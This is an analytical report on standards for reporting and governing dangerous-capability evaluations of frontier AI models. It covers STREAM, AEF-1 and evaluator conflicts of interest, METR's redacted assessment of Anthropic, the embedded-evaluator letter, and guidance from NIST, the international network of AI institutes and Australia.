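These counts include criteria that earned either half or full credit, so the 11 criteria in the first row could be worth from 5.5 to 11 points. None of the reports came close to the pass mark.

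The developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned some credit, and for eight, at least one earned full credit. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models and gave no expert scores, so its results showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

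The choice between the same two versions of the test made a large difference to OpenAI's results. OpenAI had its models pick a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But readers of the model report had no reason to suspect that o3 might have improved in a way the easier format didn't show.

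No report earned any credit on seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether it tested the recall of facts or the ability to plan.
- **Elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but not enough to judge whether testers had brought out the models' full abilities.
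- **Evidence that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have meant a higher level of risk.

Developers may have had security or commercial reasons for some of these gaps. Those reasons are a weaker excuse for the last gap, though a company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may find it hard to specify a combination in advance. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results, which they could revise later.

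The industry was probably less transparent than these three reports suggest, because the team chose companies that already disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from the same summer, recorded that Meta gave minimal detail and no quantitative results for its tests in this area.

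The scoring also depends on judgement, which Reed and colleagues found unavoidable even with a detailed rubric. They accept that other people could reasonably reach different scores. Scoring by an independent team would be a useful check, particularly since the original scorers had helped to write the criteria.

### Uptake and later versions

Version 1 still appears to be current. The drafters expected to update it and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or to AI systems that improve themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes STREAM as "currently focused on" chemical and biological weapons. It does not seem to have been extended to other risks since.

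It is also hard to find a developer that publicly claims to follow STREAM. Even SecureBio, an outside evaluator where two of the drafters worked, commits itself to AEF-1 in its published principles and does not mention STREAM, perhaps partly because STREAM is mainly for developers' model reports. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 still includes many of the details that STREAM requires, such as which safeguard was switched off, the number of runs, refusal rates and comparisons with human experts. Developers may also have improved their reports without naming STREAM, but nobody seems to have published scores for newer reports.

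### Missing settings in published AI scores

*Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) examined a narrower question on a much larger scale. It used public records of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule, it checked the records for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

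At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. When both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' records 0.0%. The study also measured how completely the records documented each benchmark and found a median of 10.7%.

A benchmark's name can leave out which version was used and who ran it. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems. The score comes from one part of a version called MATH-500, as run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another organisation could report a different score for GPT-5 on "MATH", and both scores could be correct.

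These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold. The study relied on databases that volunteers and software filled in, so a setting that a developer reported in a long model report could be missing from the database. The 0.0% result for developers makes this explanation more likely, since some of them do publish a few settings. The records also cover AI benchmarks in general, of which tests for dangerous capabilities are only a small part.

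Readers can seldom compensate for the missing settings by finding a second result, because in 98.2% of cases only one party had reported a given model's score on a given benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether such a gap comes from the prompt, randomness or an error in one of the tests.

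## The AEF-1 conditions for independent AI evaluators

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard for organisations that test AI systems built by someone else. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025. STREAM lets a developer keep a sensitive detail out of its model report if an independent third party vouches for it. AEF-1 sets conditions for that independence and includes a checklist that evaluators complete about themselves. METR completed the checklist for reports on AI companies in May and November 2026. Both times a critic pointed to ties between METR's staff and those companies that its answers did not show.

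### Who belongs to the Forum

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance*. The Forum has twelve member organisations, including METR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Guidelight, which works on AI standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* records that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators therefore helped write the conditions they have to meet, as aid agencies did with the Sphere Handbook.

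Evaluators also had a reason to want strict conditions. A developer decides who may test its unreleased models, for how long and with what information. NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic in which outside evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. A published minimum lets an evaluator who wants better terms tell the developer that its peers ask for the same.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the members are independent enough to define independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he finds that the same billionaires often invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Guidelight's chief executive used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy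 and Technology as an exception. He made his chart of these connections with a lot of help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so individual links need checking.

These ties weaken the Forum's standard as evidence of agreement, because twelve organisations that share donors and advisers are less likely to challenge one another than twelve unconnected ones. They do not show that any evaluation was biased. Bak-Coleman also objects to the research behind AEF-1. He counts 39 references, almost all about AI and about a third to the drafters' own work. He finds no sign that the drafters used medicine's decades of research on conflicts of interest.

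### From a general duty to a yes/no question

METR describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency. The independence clauses best show how the drafters turned a general requirement into one that readers can check. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the most important of these clauses.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 allows conflicts of interest as long as the evaluator clearly discloses them, including any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist question for another point in Section 2.4 is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

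That question is a good indicator in that two people with the same staff list would give the same answer, whereas they might disagree about what counts as a "potential" conflict. But it covers only one way a company can influence an evaluator. The table applies the quoted clauses, and Bak-Coleman's reading of the rest of the checklist, to invented cases in which a group tests a model for a developer.

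| Invented case | Result under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the group's budget. | Section 2.2 forbids it. |
| One of the testers also works for the developer. | The group must answer yes to the employment question. |
| One of the testers left the developer last month. | No specific question covers it. |
| One of the testers has a job offer from the developer. | No specific question covers it. |
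| A tester gave his shares in the developer to his sister. | No specific question covers it. |
| A rival of the developer controls the group's budget. | Section 2.2 does not forbid it. The group must disclose any shares the rival holds. |
| The group's main donor has invested in the developer. | No specific question covers it. |

An evaluator who kept quiet about the job offer from the company under test could still be breaching AEF-1, because the general duty in section 2.4 covers potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and the offer is plainly one. Bak-Coleman's charge that the standard is full of loopholes therefore applies better to the checklist than to the standard as a whole. In the Sphere Handbook, too, the standard is broader than any of its indicators. The gap matters more in AEF-1 because the evaluator answers the questions itself, and a reader who sees reassuring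 answers will probably not ask what the questions left out.

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a wider test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This test would catch every case in the table, but it leaves the decision to METR's judgement. A yes/no question is easier to verify, but also easier to satisfy without giving readers the information they need.

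### Past jobs and future jobs

Other fields deal with former employment by setting a look-back period. The science journal *PNAS*, for example, requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1's employment question has no such threshold because it covers only current employment.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties that the question missed. The first is in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Someone who had left OpenAI and joined METR is credited under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that person's earlier job. The second is in Transluce's report on how models respond to users with mental health problems. One co-author had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the model report for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce evaluated.

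In the third case, METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 while one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct because the evaluator did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR apparently told readers about them even though no question required it to. That counts in METR's favour, but readers learned about the conflict only from this separate disclosure, not from the checklist.

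The drafters could fix this with little downside by extending the question to anyone who has worked or consulted for the company in the past four years, or has discussed a job there. Many evaluators would then have a tie to declare, because few people have the skills to test advanced models and many of them have worked for a developer. But declaring a tie does not disqualify anyone. A rule that excluded former employees would do much more harm, since it would remove some of the people who best understand how the companies work.

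The job talks raise a harder problem than the past employment. A former employee may feel loyal or hold a grudge, and readers can't easily guess which, but someone who hopes to be hired has a clear reason to please the prospective employer. AEF-1 could require evaluators to remove such a person from the assessment, or at least to have a colleague without that interest review the person's work. Medical guideline panels already do something similar for financial ties, as the next case shows.

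### Rivals and relatives

An evaluator could also be too close to a developer's competitor. Section 2.2 mentions only control by the "system provider", the company whose system is under test. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore control a group that assesses the other without breaching that section. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

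Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is a practical example of this gap. It received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025, and AEF-1 would require it to disclose the shares if Anthropic still holds them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and an investor with a small stake usually can't control a company. A clear rule would still be useful, because an assessor partly owned by a rival might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to show it trade secrets.

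Bak-Coleman imagines a company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question on the form would reveal this. A rule could cover siblings and parents as well, but each extension makes the form longer and depends on what the evaluator knows about other people's savings. Financial regulators and journals also have to decide which relatives to cover. The general duty to disclose is more useful here than for past employment, because an evaluator who transferred the shares himself can't claim not to know about them.

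After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 as the Forum's guidelines on independence. His second post, a response to that document, concentrates on conflicts of interest and does not settle how well the standard works on access and transparency. METR's autumn assessment is a better test of those.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help to build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect. The companies hold most of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

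METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. A calculation with the benchmark index that Anthropic uses gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The employees had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work does not speed up the company by the same amount.

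The access let METR reach findings that outsiders could not have reached. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times in the model report for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published its findings on 5 November, when Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, so the company can't have welcomed that judgement. That METR was free to publish it is good evidence that Anthropic did not control the conclusions.

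There is also some evidence against a bias in the evaluators' expectations. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. People can still be biased towards a result that surprises them, but they are less likely to have set out to find it.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It could also publish its overall conclusions about risk. These terms appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text with the website's own commentary.

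Anthropic used the right extensively. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR warns that the report is not transparent about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for questions this important.

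The effect varies by finding. Readers can compare the estimate of 1.9 times with the 1.7 that Anthropic published. They are much less able to check whether the acceleration will continue because, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding of what the obstacles might be had changed several times during the assessment. It was not confident in this conclusion, and was less sure of it than of its other findings.

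Review by more experts might have helped, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. A second group of experts might have weighed it differently, and outsiders cannot tell whether METR's interpretation was the most reasonable one.

The missing evidence is also relevant to Anthropic's own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. To check this, readers would need the evidence that Anthropic removed or would have to wait for the company's own analysis.

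Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position under the policy.

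The argument about a roadmap is serious, and publishing the evidence might have been a mistake, but that does not mean Anthropic alone should decide what to remove. A company hiding an embarrassing detail could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the difference. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full text and state whether each redaction was justified. The public would then have to trust that reviewer instead of the company the report was about.

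METR's terms did give readers notice that something important is missing, which they often lack. A company that may delete evidence and forbid the evaluator to mention the deletion can make a weak report look complete. An evaluator can record in a checklist whether the developer could redact the report, whether it did so, and whether the conclusions depend on the deleted parts. Readers could then judge how much to trust the report, though they would not learn what the deleted evidence was.

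### Donors, free tokens and the next invitation

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. According to KSL, AI companies give it free access to their models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens are worth money to a research group, and the companies can stop providing them. This is a weaker tie than a fee, but readers would still want to know about it.

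Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. The Substack author Kevin Bass alleged in September 2026 that Moskovitz's fortune supports METR through two philanthropic organisations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. According to the article, Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle, a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the two organisations, wrote that it had not received the shares.

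If Moskovitz is right, nobody gets richer from a favorable report, although a foundation whose shares rise has more to give away. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Bass claims that alarming stories about AI raise Anthropic's value, while an ordinary conflict of interest would produce reassuring ones. Almost any finding could fit one theory or the other, so the findings can't settle the matter. Disclosing large donors' holdings would at least let readers argue from the same facts. AEF-1 could set another threshold, requiring this disclosure for donors who provide more than a certain share of an evaluator's budget.

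Money also affects how strict an evaluator can be. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it can turn down a contract or refuse a fee, which a small group with one client can't do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is who will pay for this work (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

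Control over future access is perhaps a company's most effective way to influence an evaluator, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with it. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to sue anyone or withhold a payment. A checklist completed at the end of an evaluation records only the relationship so far, so it doesn't capture the evaluator's hope of being invited back. Long contracts would weaken the incentive to please the developer, as would a rule that someone else chooses the evaluator.

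### The letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum's open letter of September 2026 applies similar ideas to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company. It followed a week in which the heads of several AI companies had called for such arrangements, and its signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The number of signatures has since passed 200. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
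2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even then.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

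The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of a standard with such conditions, but the letter is stricter in places. Its first condition is that "frontier AI companies" in general, not only the one being assessed, should not own or govern embedded evaluators. This closes the gap on rivals described in section 2.2, since OpenAI could no longer control a group that assesses Anthropic. Goodfire's position remains unclear, because a company that holds some of Goodfire's shares owns part of it but may not govern it. For conflicts involving past jobs, relatives and donors, the letter sets only a general duty to disclose and reduce them, much like AEF-1's.

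Of the conditions, access has the clearest benchmark. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, whereas the letter uses the access of the company's senior risk assessors, which the company already knows. An evaluator could list the systems and documents those assessors can open, then mark which of them it can open too. The indicator would be the fraction it can open, with a threshold of 100% apart from the exceptions.

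The transparency condition lets companies redact findings, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, sensitive customer information, privacy, security or public safety. McCandlish's two reasons for the redactions at Anthropic arguably fall under intellectual property and public safety, so the company might have removed most of the same evidence under the letter's terms. The letter does not define "critical" or name anyone to settle disagreements. It is also unclear whether the time limit applies to the company's review or to the redactions themselves. If the redactions expired after, say, a year, researchers could eventually check METR's conclusions.

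The letter protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive company information, a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account, and it isn't clear from public information who is right. Either way, the fifth condition includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and these are of little use if staff think they could lose their jobs for them. A future version could require companies to state in writing what employees may tell an evaluator.

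### The contracts since September

In its contracts of November 2026, OpenAI took on four organisations, as the letter's second condition recommends. It fell well short on access, because it controls whom Apollo Research may interview and what Transluce may see, which conflicts with the idea that an outsider should see what a senior employee sees. Even METR, with plenty of money and public attention, could not get the access it had proposed.

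Apollo's contract also shows why future access matters. It lasts four months, so Apollo will soon depend on OpenAI to renew it. That does not mean Apollo will soften its findings, and a short trial is a reasonable way to begin an unfamiliar arrangement. But readers of Apollo's report should know whether a renewal was under discussion while Apollo was writing it.

Anthropic's autumn assessment was not formally an embedded evaluation. McCandlish described it as separate from the evaluators the company has promised to embed, and the work began before the letter appeared. Judged by the letter's conditions, it did well on access and on freedom to reach unflattering conclusions, but badly on the release of evidence. OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, restrict what some evaluators can see. Restricting access is probably more damaging than restricting release, because evaluators can warn that the public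 version of a document they have read leaves something out, but may not know that a document they were never shown exists.

### Who holds anyone to the conditions

AEF-1 depends on evaluators to apply it to themselves. The letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. METR's staff helped to write the standard and Transluce chairs the body that issued it, so adoption is still largely limited to organisations involved in producing it. Bak-Coleman, a critic and blogger who had no access to the evaluators' files, seems to have made the first detailed outside check of the completed checklists. He could do this because METR and Transluce had published their staff credits and disclosures, and an evaluator that published less would have been harder to criticise.

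Evaluators also have few ways to hold developers to the conditions. They can refuse to work on worse terms, but a developer can then hire someone less demanding, such as a consultancy that never adopted AEF-1. Refusal works only if the groups with the rarest skills act together. The Forum could organise that, although its members compete for the same few invitations. METR's contract with OpenAI also suggests they will accept less than they ask for. They may be right to, since partial access can still reveal a problem that nobody outside the company would otherwise have found.

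The letter calls for conditions like these to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". Enforcement would need a body with power over the companies. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary. A law could require evaluators to meet AEF-1. If its drafters first extended section 2.2 to competitors, the law would also prevent a company from choosing a tester that its rival controls. Without a look-back period, a company could satisfy the law with an evaluator who had left its payroll the week before.

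## Guidance from government AI institutes and standards bodies

A law could make AEF-1 binding, but governments have so far mostly published advice on AI testing. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes completed a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. NIST, the American standards agency, is preparing a draft standard on AI testing, and the Australian government has a technical standard with 148 numbered criteria for AI systems in its own agencies. An outsider could check whether evaluators and agencies follow many of these instructions, especially those about keeping records, but none of the instructions sets a score that an AI system must reach.

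### The international network's best-practice document

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the work of ten network members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members completed the document around a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

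The document covers automated tests of a model's abilities, in which software or a second model grades the answers. It is for evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. The network also left out safeguard testing, agent tests, human uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of how a model tends to behave.

Automated tests are a sensible place to begin, because the network expects new evaluators to start with them. But used alone, they are only the lightest tier of UK AISI's testing. The network's members plan to write about agents next.

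### How evaluators should run a test

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then choose a benchmark, read some of its questions where possible, and record what it is supposed to measure. They should do small runs to catch errors before the full test, and read transcripts after it, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions, refused to answer or found the answers online.

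The most specific guidance concerns elicitation, in which evaluators often reword prompts and change settings to raise a model's score. If they report the score from the best-performing wording, some of the improvement may be luck with those particular questions. The network therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

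Dividing the questions this way makes the final score less precise. With the 200-question test from the first example, an evaluator might use four questions for experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If the model gets 80% of those 50 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%, twice as wide as with all 200 questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since an evaluator with a very large set doesn't need to use most of it for tuning. A checker should therefore verify that the sets don't overlap, and not treat the percentages as thresholds.

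### Which instructions an outsider could check

The instructions range from exact record-keeping to advice that leaves no trace.

| Instruction to evaluators | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Record the model version, provider, code version and settings. | Yes. Each item is present or absent. |
| Keep full logs of the model's answers and of any model that graded them. | Yes, if the evaluator shows the logs. |
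| Report the uncertainty of results. | Yes, but judging the calculation takes some statistics. |
| Tune prompts on different questions from those in the final test. | Partly. Logs show which questions the model answered in each run, but not which ones the staff had read. |
| Compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. | Partly. The network does not define "representative". |
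| Investigate substantial differences from published scores. | Partly. The network does not define "substantial". |
| Consider whether the test's difficulty suits its purpose. | No, unless the evaluator writes down the reasoning. |

Even the checkable items can be checked only by someone with access to the evaluators' records. The network says evaluators should keep their logs, but it does not tell them to show the logs to anyone, and it names nobody to check compliance.

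Preregistration would be easy to verify. The document's glossary describes it as best practice and defines it as planning, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the model begins, but none of the steps in the main text includes it. A dated plan held by a third party would help catch selective publication, which STREAM cannot detect.

### What the network had left unsettled

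In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions that the members and AI companies had left open at a meeting in San Diego in 2025:

- Should every test have a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
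- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone?

By July, three institutes had published papers on some of these topics. Canada's paper recommends openness by default. Singapore's paper recommends testing systems in realistic settings and measuring both the outcome and how the system reaches it. France's paper recommends that evaluators ask which results would change a decision, and that they start with light tests. The best-practice document still lists the choice of priorities as an open question.

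UK AISI listed no paper on report templates, the question that matters most for a measurable standard. A fixed template would give checkers a list of items to tick, while a flexible one would let each evaluator decide what to leave out. The July document also has no step for considering different languages and cultures, although the members agreed in February that tests should do so, because safeguards may work differently in them.

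### NIST's zero draft

A zero draft is a detailed proposal for a standard, which NIST writes with public input and then submits to a private standards organisation. Committees of experts can take a long time to agree on a standard. NIST hopes that they will finish sooner if they start with a thorough text, and that more kinds of people will contribute. The plan for the standard on AI testing has five steps:

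1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments, which it did in 2025.
2. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
4. If the committee agrees, it proposes the project to a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.
5. The subcommittee negotiates the final text, and NIST has no more influence than any other typical contributor.

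NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a general framework and doesn't prescribe test methods, which NIST considered too changeable to standardise. Nobody can generally prove that a large model will behave as specified, so testers have to report probabilities. Organisations also test for different reasons, so one list of methods would suit some of them badly. A developer may want to find faults, a buyer to compare suppliers, and an auditor to check whether a system conforms to a standard.

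The outline instead focuses on terms and on how an organisation should choose its objectives. NIST uses "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. A system could pass verification but fail validation if the client had asked for the wrong thing. NIST also warns that an organisation that defines security too narrowly may test only the model and miss a weakness in the servers around it.

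The part on documentation comes closest to measurable requirements. NIST asks evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they chose one objective over another. Each of these could become a yes/no indicator, as in STREAM.

On 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for comments, NIST still listed the testing text as an outline. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, described the agency as working on concrete text. The first full zero draft, released in July 2026, covers the public documentation of AI models and datasets instead (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). It lists the fields that developers should or could fill in, so it may be easier to check than the testing standard.

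NIST has published other drafts on testing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method with which organisations design their own assessments, so two organisations could both follow it and get results that are not comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on uplift studies, released in November with comments due by 22 February. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The international network's document also draws heavily on a NIST text about benchmarks and links to the version NIST released for comment in January.

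### What the developers asked for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, welcomed NIST's outline but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted such AI with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so testers know in advance what to check. A general-purpose model may have abilities in biology or hacking that are much harder to specify beforehand.

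The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a finished system, whose safeguards can change its behaviour. It asked NIST to clarify whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets a standard. It recommended experts with advanced degrees and laboratory experience for tests in fields such as biology.

The developers were therefore asking for more detail than NIST had offered. Their point about experts could become an indicator, such as whether a virologist with laboratory experience helped design the test. But the Forum also asked NIST to draw on its own technical reports, which would bring the companies' existing practices into the standard. Business groups liked the voluntary approach too, and Richards (2025) praised it in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

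Another of the Forum's requests, to measure marginal risk, would need careful wording. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is a reasonable measure for a model that only repeats a textbook. But if the comparison includes AI models already on the market, each new model may add little danger beyond the last, and every model could pass while the total danger grows. A standard could prevent this by using a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without AI.

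### Australia's numbered criteria

Australia belongs to the international network, but its government's technical standard for AI differs greatly from the network's document. It divides the life of an AI system into stages, from design to shutdown, and marks every criterion "required" or "recommended". Of the 148 criteria, 90 are required and 58 recommended. In the evaluation stage, 15 of 19 are required. The standard recommends, but does not require, red teaming and deciding how to measure what share of the system the tests cover.

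Unlike the network's long series of "should" and "consider" statements, these labels show an agency which criteria it can't skip. But they don't make the criteria measurable, and none of the 148 criteria contains a number. One required criterion reads, in full, "Monitor safety", and an agency could claim to meet it by glancing at a dashboard once a week.

Criterion 68 is more exact, requiring agencies to separate the data used to train a model from the data used to validate and test it, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen. Suppose an agency builds a model to sort benefit claims, using 8,000 claims for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The agency could give a checker a dated list of the claims in each set. A simple program could then count the claims that appear in more than one set, and the natural threshold for that count is zero.

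The checker would also have to look for claims that are almost the same. If one person filed similar claims in March and April, and the first is in the training set and the second in the test set, no record appears twice, but the model is tested on a claim much like one it was trained on. Someone has to decide how similar claims in the two sets may be, or require the agency to keep all of a person's claims in one set.

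An agency that buys a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data. It could ask the supplier for a written assurance, which is weak evidence, or write new test questions after training ends and keep them private. A useful indicator for criterion 68 would therefore specify different evidence for models an agency trains than for models it buys.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many agencies meet the Australian criteria or how many evaluators follow the network's document, which is only a few months old. NIST's testing standard has no text yet, so nobody can use it. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether any of these documents has improved a test.

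### Whether to set a minimum before the science settles

The main argument for waiting is that a standard could lock in a bad method. International standards take time to revise, while a benchmark can stop distinguishing between the best models once they all score near the top. A premature minimum could also misdirect effort. The network warns that automating grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score. If a standard required an automated test, an evaluator with ten days might run it and skip the work with experts. Test scores are also unstable, so any threshold would be hard to defend.

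Waiting for settled evidence also has risks, because companies are releasing models now. The people NIST consulted wanted standards quickly, to meet urgent needs and to keep governance frameworks from diverging. If official bodies wait, companies' own practices may become the standard by default. It is also unclear when the evidence would count as settled. CONSORT, for example, covers blinding even though the evidence on it is still mixed.

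The arguments for waiting apply much more to methods and scores than to records. Whichever elicitation technique is best, readers need to know which one an evaluator used. NIST itself wants AI evaluators to explain their methods in more detail than other fields may need, because AI systems and the objectives of testing them are complex. This supports setting a minimum for reporting early, even if thresholds for results have to wait. Standardized records would also help researchers find out which methods work.

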